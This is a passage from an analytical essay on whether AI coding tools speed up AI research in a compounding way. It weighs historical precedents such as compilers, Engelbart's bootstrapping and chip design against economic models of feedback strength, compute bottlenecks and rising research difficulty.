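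One new model is unlikely to settle the question. In the example with three generations, the constant and compounding forecasts are identical for the first generation and less than two months apart after the second. An unusually good idea or a delayed training run could easily hide a difference that small.

The comparison with compilers could also be historically wrong. If earlier tools kept taking over new kinds of research work as they improved, the long-run trend in AI progress already includes the effect of tools doing a growing share of the work. In that case, a forecast that extends the trend might be accurate even if AI coding tools have a much larger effect than any compiler had.

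## The case that earlier tools also helped to build their successors

Programmers use old compilers to write new ones, and engineers design new chips on computers that contain old ones. Both practices go back decades, so the past growth of computing already includes the effect of tools helping to build better tools. AI research has relied on those compilers and chips from the start. If coding assistants only continue this process, a forecaster who extends the long-run trend in AI progress has already accounted for them.

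### Engelbart's plan for tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson made the general argument in late 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson says that one tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can run in a circle, with tool A aiding B, B aiding C and C aiding A. Such circles contribute to growth, and if the circle is short and the aid strong, the tools in it can improve together very quickly. These bursts usually run out, though, and Hanson counts at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

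That count is a reason, though a rather indirect one, to expect the next set of tools to continue the trend too. AI research could go several times as fast for years without adding enough to world output to qualify as a fourth burst.

Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that improve each other and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart's 1962 paper "Augmenting Human Intellect" proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including the problem of building better computer tools.

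Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because the research itself required a lot of programming, so making programmers more effective would also speed up the research. A group of four to six people would build tools for their own programming and use each one in building the next. He saw no need for careful measurement at first, since a real gain ought to be obvious, and would use more formal methods only if no gain had appeared after a year. Later, one team would keep improving the researchers' own tools while another turned the results into practical systems for other people. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping. AI companies do something similar when their researchers use new coding agents before the public can.

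The team built a good part of what Engelbart had described. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concludes that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. In Hanson's view, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

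One team that lost its funding is weak evidence about how strong the feedback was. Hanson was also asking whether a small group could overtake the rest of the world, and a team could fall far short of that and still work twice as fast as before. But Hanson's explanation fits what happened next. Other people adopted the mouse, hypertext and video calls and improved them over decades, so the feedback from Engelbart's tools spread across the whole computer industry and became part of its ordinary growth.

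### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that the feedback from Engelbart's tools was too weak, partly because the computer helped with only a small part of the work. Cutting and pasting is much easier on a screen than on a typewriter, but most of the effort of writing goes into finding good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the effort tenfold, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Most of the advances the team used also came from other people. If the team produced only 1% of them, becoming 50% more productive would speed up its progress by 0.5%.

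Yudkowsky suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems. Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that a large gain in office work could still not matter, because the feedback depends on how much the tool helps people make the next one.

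Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year. That person's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. But if someone holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, their holdings grow by 4% a year. A word processor is like the single bond if it makes its developers a little faster once and does nothing for later versions.

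Hanson never accepted that this separated AI from older technology. Many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they had previously had to take as given, and he saw no reason to call only some of them recursive. He also doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between a tremendous influence and a slight one in a realistic model. Yudkowsky answered by treating the difference as one of degree. He proposed giving the people who make a tool a much better or much worse version of it and seeing how much their rate of progress changes. Nobody has run that experiment on an industry, but the history of older tools gives some idea of the result.

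### What compilers gained

Before compilers, programmers mostly wrote the machine's own instructions or something close to them. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reports that preparing a problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer in the mid-1950s. Backus's team at IBM wanted the computer to write its own instructions from formulas that looked like ordinary mathematics, and expected this to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. The compiler took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work to build.

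Backus and colleagues write that experience confirmed their expectations, but they give figures for only one job. A programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote the program in four hours. It had 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a task speedup of about 6. They warn that a single job, picked by the people who built the system, is seldom a good measure.

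The saving on the whole problem was smaller. Even if all the preparation had been coding and debugging, cutting it to a fifth would have reduced a $100 cost to about $47, so the same budget would have covered 2.1 times as much work.

The example also shows that the share of machine-written code can mean little. The computer produced all 1,000 instructions that ran, so in that sense it was already writing all of the code in 1957. People came to use the word "code" for the 47 statements instead. AI now writes over 80% of Anthropic's approved code, but that share alone doesn't distinguish AI from a compiler.

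Nearly thirty years later, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive. High-level languages, such as FORTRAN, need a compiler or similar program to translate them for the machine. Brooks gave no measurement to support the figure, though it is close to what IBM's team had predicted.

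Brooks divides the difficulties of programming into two kinds. *Accidental* difficulties, such as keeping track of where the machine stores each number, come from the tools. *Essential* difficulties, chiefly working out exactly what the program should do, come from the problem. High-level languages removed many accidental difficulties at once, and Brooks argues that later languages had less left to remove. Time-sharing, which let several people use a computer at once and get quick answers, ran into a similar limit, because nobody notices further improvement once a response takes less than about a tenth of a second.

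This history partly supports the view that AI continues an old pattern. Compilers made instructions easier to write, time-sharing shortened the wait for results, and the Unix programming environment made it easier to get programs to work together. But programming tools spread into these new kinds of work only because people kept inventing different ones. Each tool gave a large gain and then approached its limit.

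Brooks predicted that no single development in the following decade would make programmers ten times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a tool that removed every accidental difficulty could give a tenfold gain only if those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of the work. Brooks also applied the argument to the AI of 1986, because the hard part of building software "is deciding what one wants to say, not saying it." Compilers can't help with that decision, but current coding agents can help with some of it, since they draft specifications, suggest experiments and look for the cause of a failure. Brooks's argument is therefore now one of the better reasons for treating AI tools differently from compilers.

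Compilers also make programs run faster, but this progress has been very slow. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting observed that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. According to slides from IBM (2002), he based this on a fourfold gain over 36 years, or roughly 4% a year. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) compares his observation with Moore's law, which says that chip capacity doubles every 18 to 24 months. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 260,000-fold in 36 years.

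The fourfold gain comes from comparing the same program compiled with no optimisation and with full optimisation. IBM calls this comparison generous, and the FORTRAN paper suggests why. The 1957 compiler already avoided computing the same quantity twice and aimed to match the speed of hand-written programs, so compiler researchers had achieved part of the fourfold gain by early in the 36-year period.

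The comparison does leave out programs that people wrote only because a compiler made them practical. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, quotes Proebsting's own conclusion that research on programming languages might do better to concentrate on programmers' productivity, which is where Brooks found the factor of five.

Faster programs could hardly have created a strong feedback loop in compiler development. A 4% annual gain in program speed also makes compilers run 4% faster each year, but waiting for a compiler to run is a small part of the work of inventing a better one.

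### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is a program, so it can translate its own source code, the text that its programmers write. Developers write GCC, a widely used free compiler, in languages that GCC compiles, and its standard build has three stages. First, an existing compiler translates the source code of the new GCC. The resulting program contains all the new optimisations but doesn't benefit from them, because the old compiler translated it. Second, this program compiles the same source code, producing a copy of GCC that does benefit from them. Third, that copy compiles the source code once more.

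The second and third copies should be identical, since both come from the same source code translated by the same rules. The build compares them, and a difference means there is an error, so a compiler that kept improving itself would fail this check every time.

Yudkowsky uses the self-compiling compiler as an example of feedback that does not keep producing improvements. An optimising compiler makes a program faster without changing what it does. When it compiles itself, the result is a faster compiler that uses the same optimisations as before.

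Some compilers are an exception because they don't have time to try every optimisation they could, so a faster one would find more in the same time. Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster and each later round adds a fifth of the gain before it. The total speedup goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never exceeds 25%. The feedback makes the original improvement worth a quarter more than it first appeared, but somebody has to invent another optimisation to go beyond 25%.

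EURISKO, a 1980s AI program built by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closer to inventing its own improvements. It used rules of thumb to solve problems such as designing a fleet for the war game Traveller, at which it became champion. It also had rules for suggesting new rules, and could change those too. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. But its improvements did not lead to enough further ones, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it weed out its rules.

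EURISKO shows that a program can rewrite the rules it uses for self-improvement and still run out of ideas. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of abstract insight. Hanson prefers Lenat's own explanation, which led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to build a large shared store of knowledge for AI systems. Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson argues that clever design achieves little without a lot of content. If Hanson is right, EURISKO's failure is a poor guide to language models, because their training gives them far more knowledge.

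### Machine learning frameworks

Machine-learning frameworks are a more recent precedent, which AI researchers built for their own use. A neural network's *gradient* shows which way to adjust each of its internal numbers during training to reduce its error. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, recalls in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that researchers used to derive gradients by hand for each family of models and then write code to compute them, which was slow and prone to error.

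Theano, a framework from the University of Montreal, automated this step. A researcher described the network as a series of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and Theano combined the known derivatives of those operations using the chain rule of calculus. Researchers could change a network's design and train it without doing new algebra. This saved time on each model and made it worth trying designs that nobody would have bothered to work out by hand.

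Drexler credits Theano and its successors with turning neural networks from a specialised practice into a widely accessible one. Drexler writes that this, together with huge datasets and computing on graphics chips, set off the deep learning revolution. The contribution of these frameworks is hard to separate from that of data and hardware, which improved in the same years. None of these claims includes an estimate of labour uplift to compare with those for AI assistants.

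The large community of builders and users that Hanson describes also improved the frameworks. Google's engineers built TensorFlow, and Facebook's researchers built PyTorch, which let users run and debug a network line by line. PyTorch later gained a compiler that speeds up models with little change to their code. The networks that researchers trained with Theano could recognise images, but they couldn't write a framework like TensorFlow. Theano helped its successors mostly by attracting people to the field. More researchers produced more successes, which gave companies a reason to pay engineers to build better frameworks.

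Drexler uses the term "systemic recursive improvement" for a process in which many specialised tools speed up AI research and that research improves many of the tools. For example, newer methods of searching for good training settings often need a tenth of the computing needed to try every combination on a grid, so researchers can run more ambitious experiments. Drexler expects only a small gain from easing any single bottleneck, but thinks that removing all of them would be revolutionary.

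This account supports the view that today's AI tools belong to an older process, since it has no moment at which a machine takes over its own improvement. But it doesn't support extending the old trend unchanged, because Drexler expects research to accelerate as automation spreads and language models do more of the work of understanding tasks, choosing tools and judging results.

### Computers that help to design computers

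Chip design is the strongest precedent because chips are used directly to make their successors. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, and software converts the description into components, arranges them on the chip, connects them and tests the result. A faster chip runs this software faster. Nobody could arrange billions of components by hand, so modern chips could not exist without earlier computers.

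A tool can be essential to building its successor even if improving the tool speeds up that work only slightly. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers at the chipmaker Intel had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed computers from 2018 with no information about how to build them. He guessed that computing power would double every 19 months with the old computers and every 17 with the new ones, instead of every 18. Computing power that doubles every 18 to 24 months grows roughly 30 to 100 times as great in ten years, so his guess implies that each doubling of the engineers' computing power speeds up progress in chips by only about 1%.

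Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and asked anyone who had to correct him. His guess for the old computers looks too optimistic, because engineers in 2008 had to design and test chips far larger than the machines of 1998 could easily handle, but his guess for the new computers could still be right. A better version of a tool may hardly speed up the work, even if the work would stop without the tool, because engineers also need time to think and factories take years to build.

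Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imaginary case in which the engineers are simulated minds running on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. If nothing interrupted this pattern, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky assumes that factories and testing equipment speed up as well, and says that the scenario is unrealistic.

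By Scott's account, actual chips had followed the steady exponential path of Moore's law for over 25 years, without the shortening intervals of the imaginary case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists semiconductors among the traditional industries in which even stable progress takes ever more research effort. So computers that helped design computers did not produce self-sustaining acceleration.

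A steady trend in chip progress doesn't show that faster computers gave little help in designing their successors. Each generation of chips was also harder to design, and faster computers may have done a lot of the work needed to keep up. The trend shows only the net effect of better tools, a growing workforce and rising difficulty. Extending it is safe as long as the balance between them holds.

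AI agents could disrupt it, because they make Yudkowsky's imaginary case partly real. An agent that does engineering work runs on chips, so better chips let it work faster or let more copies of it run. AlphaEvolve already helps with Google's AI chips, but people still do much of the thinking, and new designs still take years to come into use.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A sharp division between tools that help to build their successors and tools that don't is therefore hard to defend. All the older tools did so to some degree. What could set AI apart is how much of each improvement comes back as further improvement, which Yudkowsky calls *k* and Burtsev calls R. If an idea makes a tool 20% better at first, and every gain returns as another gain *k* times as large, the total approaches

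20% / (1 − k)

as long as *k* is below 1. The compiler in Yudkowsky's example has a *k* of 0.2. The table adds two stronger loops:

| k | The idea alone | After one return | After two returns | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38% | 54% | 200% |

If *k* had always been 0.2 in computing, every new idea would have contributed a quarter more progress than its direct effect. The long-run trend would already include that extra quarter, so a forecaster extending it would not need to add anything for feedback. But if AI tools raised *k* to 0.5, each idea would contribute 1.6 times as much as before, and extending the old trend would give too low a forecast. Progress would still not run away, because the feedback would fade without new ideas. The dispute over whether past growth already includes the feedback is therefore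 about whether *k* has stayed the same.

Yudkowsky guessed that making Intel's engineers use ten-year-old computers would have slowed progress by only about 5%. A similar test gives a rough comparison for AI tools. The value gain that METR's respondents reported rose from 1.3 to 2 times in a year, so giving them year-old tools would cut the value of their work by about a third. If the same held for AI researchers, and labour had the weight of 0.55 that Kwa uses, their research would go about 21% slower.

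Neither figure is reliable, since one comes from self-reports by technical workers in general and the other is an outsider's guess. But even if the real gains from AI were half as large (1.15 and 1.5 times), going back one year would slow research by about 14%. The comparison suggests that AI research depends much more on having the latest model than chip design did on having the latest computer. It doesn't give a value for *k*, which also depends on how much speeding up research improves the next model.

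AI tools may also change where ideas come from. With compilers and frameworks, people supplied every new idea, and the tools made each one somewhat more valuable. Coding agents have begun to produce a few ideas themselves, including AlphaEvolve's faster kernel and the four NanoGPT records, though most of these are small. AIDE² improved a research agent, but the improved agent was no better than the human-built one at finding more improvements. These results go some way beyond what a compiler does, but they are still compatible with a modest *k*.

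AI coding tools therefore still differ from compilers, but only in how much they help to build their successors. The old trend could still be a good forecast if the additional help from AI stays small, or if scarce computing power and harder problems offset it.

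## The case that scarce compute and harder problems cancel the feedback

Research tends to get harder as a field advances. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time because people found the easiest improvements first. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

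Economic models of AI progress therefore include the feedback loop without assuming that it compounds. It compounds only if the extra research that each new AI model makes possible outweighs the extra difficulty of the next step, and if other inputs, such as computing power, don't hold the work back.

### When each generation is harder than the last

In the earlier example, each of three model generations would take 12 months of research without AI. AI's speedup starts at 1.2, and each new model multiplies it by 1.2. The table adds rising difficulty:

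| Extra research each generation needs | First (months) | Second | Third | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% more than the last | 10 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 27.6 |
| 20% more than the last | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 30% more than the last | 10 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 32.6 |

If difficulty rises by 20%, a forecaster who measured a speedup of 1.2, held it constant and ignored this rise would correctly predict 30 months, but only because the two mistakes cancel. If difficulty rises by 30%, progress slows even though AI helps more with every generation. A static estimate then understates how much AI helps, but the forecast based on it is too optimistic about progress.

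Burtsev expresses this balance as a single number, the R from the earlier discussion of delays:

R = (χ × a) / σ

The numerator is the realised gain from Burtsev's earlier formula, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. In the example, R is about 1.9 if research gets 10% harder with each generation, exactly 1 (the threshold for compounding) at 20%, and about 0.7 at 30%.

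Because R is a ratio, a company can speed up progress by hiring more people or buying more chips without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that gains are compounding. Compounding can also go unnoticed, because when R first rises above 1 it is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress.

R can also be higher for an industry than for any company in it. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to further gains, 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at the other, which copies or buys the improvement. Neither company has an R above 1 by itself, but together they have an R of 1.1.

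### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues break the balance into measurable parts. They hold the number of researchers and the supply of compute fixed and follow a small improvement around the loop. They express each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%.

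The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency rises by 1%, the developer can use the same chips to train a model that is *c*% more capable. That model does more of the research. If each 1% increase in capability adds *e*% to research effort, effort rises by e × c percent. If each 1% increase in effort raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by *s*%, that improvement rises by s × e × c percent. The value of *s* may well be below 1, since researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work.

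Higher efficiency also affects how hard the next improvement is to find. Let *d* be the percentage change in yearly improvement that comes directly from having 1% more efficiency, with research effort unchanged. Efficiency that is 1% higher needs 1% more improvement per year just to keep growing at the same rate. Growth therefore speeds up only if

d + s × e × c > 1

If *d* were above 1, progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI. Studies of software and AI research, like those of older industries, find nothing of the kind. With *d* below 1, the condition becomes

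[s / (1 − d)] × e × c > 1

The first term is the *return to research*, which combines the benefit of extra effort with the rising difficulty of the problems. Estimating it doesn't require measuring *s* and *d* separately. If efficiency has been growing steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two terms are how strongly research effort responds to capability and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

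### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take *c* from the relationship between models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and their training compute. On a scale where one ECI point multiplies capability by a fixed amount, *c* is about 6.5. The remaining term, *e*, must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

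Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have had to become 15% more productive when its staff switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

No one has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a company survey. Compounded evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Averaging 15% per point would have required roughly a ninefold uplift.

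Even 9% is probably too high for that period. People tend to exaggerate such gains, and the survey covered staff productivity, whereas research effort also includes compute. With Kwa's weight of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold labour uplift multiplies research effort by 2.1, or about 5% per point.

But the threshold could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research effort only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower.

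The biggest weakness of the calibration is that 9% is an average. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself for most of 2025 and early 2026, but much weaker evidence about the next model.

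A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, every 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further improvement of a little under 0.6%. By the earlier formula, 1 / (1 − k), progress would eventually be more than twice as fast as without AI's help, as long as compute and staff kept growing at their usual rates.

### The return to research after full automation

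The condition is simpler if AI does all the research. An algorithm that halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many, so research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The last two terms then multiply to 1, and the condition is just that the return to research exceeds 1.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the return in terms of doublings. If doubling all the research done so far makes software more than twice as good, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Human population once grew this way. It took about 1,100 years to go from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to go from 3.2 to 6.4 billion, because more people meant both more farmers and more ideas about farming. Such acceleration always ends, because the return falls below 1 as the process nears physical limits.

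Forethought estimates that the return for AI software is around 1 and that the chance of acceleration after full automation is about 50%. Chan and colleagues use higher estimates of the return, between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for the return extends well below 1.

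Chan and colleagues explain why the estimates could be too high or too low. The estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise the estimated return.

Better data on efficiency progress could narrow the range of predicted outcomes. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration never sustains itself when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its assumed range, but does 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

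### Experiments

A coding agent can prepare a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs chips to run them. How much this limits research depends on whether better thinking can substitute for more computing power. For example, researchers could choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones.

Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*. At 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and extra labour is useless without extra compute. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much faster research becomes when only labour increases, if both inputs start with equal weight:

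| Elasticity of substitution | Labour uplift of 2 | Labour uplift of 4 | Labour uplift of 10 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 | No limit |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. The paper uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. This is what we would expect if they can easily substitute compute for staff, and it gives an elasticity of 2.58.

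The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from 0. More efficient algorithms would not relieve the compute shortage, because companies use them to train larger models, and experiments have to grow to match. With an elasticity below 1, the loop can sustain itself only if research gets easier as it advances.

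The second result depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company had the compute to run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs only 10%. Some runs may be classified differently in the two estimates, but such a large gap makes the result hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both models and do not say which is right.

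The effect of scarce compute depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will work on large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that AI might help them do it better. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, a method that always worked at a thousandth of full size would not be enough, because experiments would still grow along with the leading models. The fraction needed would have to keep shrinking.

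Companies can also buy more chips. Better models bring in more revenue and investment to pay for them, which creates a second feedback loop. AI could eventually help to design and build the chips too. Forethought estimates that, once AI and robots do all the work, the chance of sustained acceleration is about 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production, both higher than for software. But both hardware loops are much slower than the software loop, so scarce compute could delay an acceleration for years without preventing it.

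### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Some algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to perform equally well. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years. At that size, the innovations they tested together made training only about 8 times more efficient, and most made it less than twice as efficient on their own.

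Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that matter more as training runs grow. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Extrapolating from their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch made training 352 times more efficient at the scale of 2023 training runs. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, which improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct.

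If this is right, estimates of algorithmic progress partly measure the growth of compute. Researchers invented the transformer once, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because companies kept training larger models. AI agents that found new algorithms just as quickly would benefit less from them if training runs stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute times the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With compute at 10, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more compute. These better algorithms are also hard to discover, because they look unimpressive in the small experiments that researchers can run in large numbers.

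The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from small models. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, people and AI agents would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the pattern can support arguments for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

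### Data and judgement

According to Epoch AI, better data may have contributed more to past progress than better algorithms. If so, a shortage of new data could limit the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Removing bad text from a dataset could also help less over time, because it is largely a one-time gain.

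Training environments with automatic checks partly get around this limit. AI research suits them because a computer can quickly test whether a change makes training faster. A question in biology may need a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. The loop could therefore speed up progress in coding, mathematics and AI research more than in other areas. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration.

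People's judgement about what to study may also be hard to replace, however many copies of a model a company runs. Standard economic models add up all research labour as if it were interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that they therefore imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is wrong, a company with a million copies of a model with mediocre judgement could still depend on a few good researchers. But by the same argument, an AI model with excellent judgement is worth more than the economic models imply, since no number of copies of a weaker one could match it.

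### Growth spurts that run out

AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows once AI has exhausted the improvements available in the parts it is good at.

If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law keeps the total efficiency gain below a factor of 2. Halving the cost of that process makes training 1.33 times as efficient, but halving it again brings a further gain of only 1.2 times. Some parts of training also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

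METR found signs of this in July 2026, when it measured how an AI agent's gains on the NanoGPT speedrun grew with spending. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results came from a single run, and a newer model might get further before levelling off.

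If every new model starts another spurt, the average pace could stay high for years. But someone who measured AI's contribution early in a spurt and assumed it stayed constant would overestimate what the same model could contribute later, so static estimates are not always too low.

Burtsev's simulations show that a temporary burst of faster progress can leave a lasting lead. In one, R rises slightly above 1 and soon falls back as research gets harder, but the simulated AI still gets halfway to its capability limit in 13 years. It takes 21 years if R never reaches 1, and 24 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the settings for illustration, so these times are not forecasts.

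Ord also thinks it particularly likely that each generation takes some minimum time. If so, progress would stop accelerating and continue at a fast, steady pace until improvements started to run out.

### Davidson's reply

In a note dated 12 November 2026, Davidson used METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic to test each step of the loop. In the first two steps, better models provide more research labour, and more labour increases total effort. Together, these steps make up *e* in the condition above. In the third step, more effort leads to better models. This step combines the return to research with *c*.

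Davidson changed his mind most about the first step. He now thinks it is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in ECI led to a large rise in quality-adjusted research labour. This supports the suspicion that the average of 9% per point is out of date.

On the *second step*, Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the strongest bottleneck view, which he has seen economists endorse. On that view, faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute also grows faster. Progress roughly doubled, and Davidson assumes that only labour growth had sped up. If so, the top row of the table is ruled out, but people dispute whether Anthropic's compute kept to its earlier trend.

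The evidence doesn't rule out a bottleneck that becomes serious later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible kind. In the table, a labour uplift of 4 makes research 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.7 and twice as fast if it is 1, so a single doubling of the pace can't reliably distinguish the two. The difference becomes clear only with much larger uplifts, because research can never become more than 5 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7 but has no limit with an elasticity of 1.

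It also doesn't settle whether algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs, because compute was still growing while progress sped up. Davidson counts METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against that dependence. He thinks the second step is stronger than he had believed, but that compute could still stop the acceleration.

Davidson changed his view of the *third step* only slightly. Some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so a given amount of research effort achieved more than he had expected. But if the benefits of reinforcement learning run out, that higher return could turn out to be another temporary increase.

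In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson also makes a quick best guess that full automation would make software improve 3.3 times as fast if the feedback stayed below the threshold and compute kept growing at a constant rate. If software accounts for half of AI progress and compute growth for the other half, AI as a whole would improve about 2.1 times as fast. A forecast based on the pre-automation pace would then predict less than half of the actual progress, even with no intelligence explosion.

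## How the measured speedup has changed from one model generation to the next

Any forecast of the feedback loop needs an estimate of how much AI helps people now. In the most careful experiment on this question, which used tools from early 2025, AI made programmers slower. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. The tools clearly improved in between, but the people, the work and the method of measurement also differed, so it is hard to say how quickly an estimate goes out of date.

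### A slowdown with the tools of early 2025

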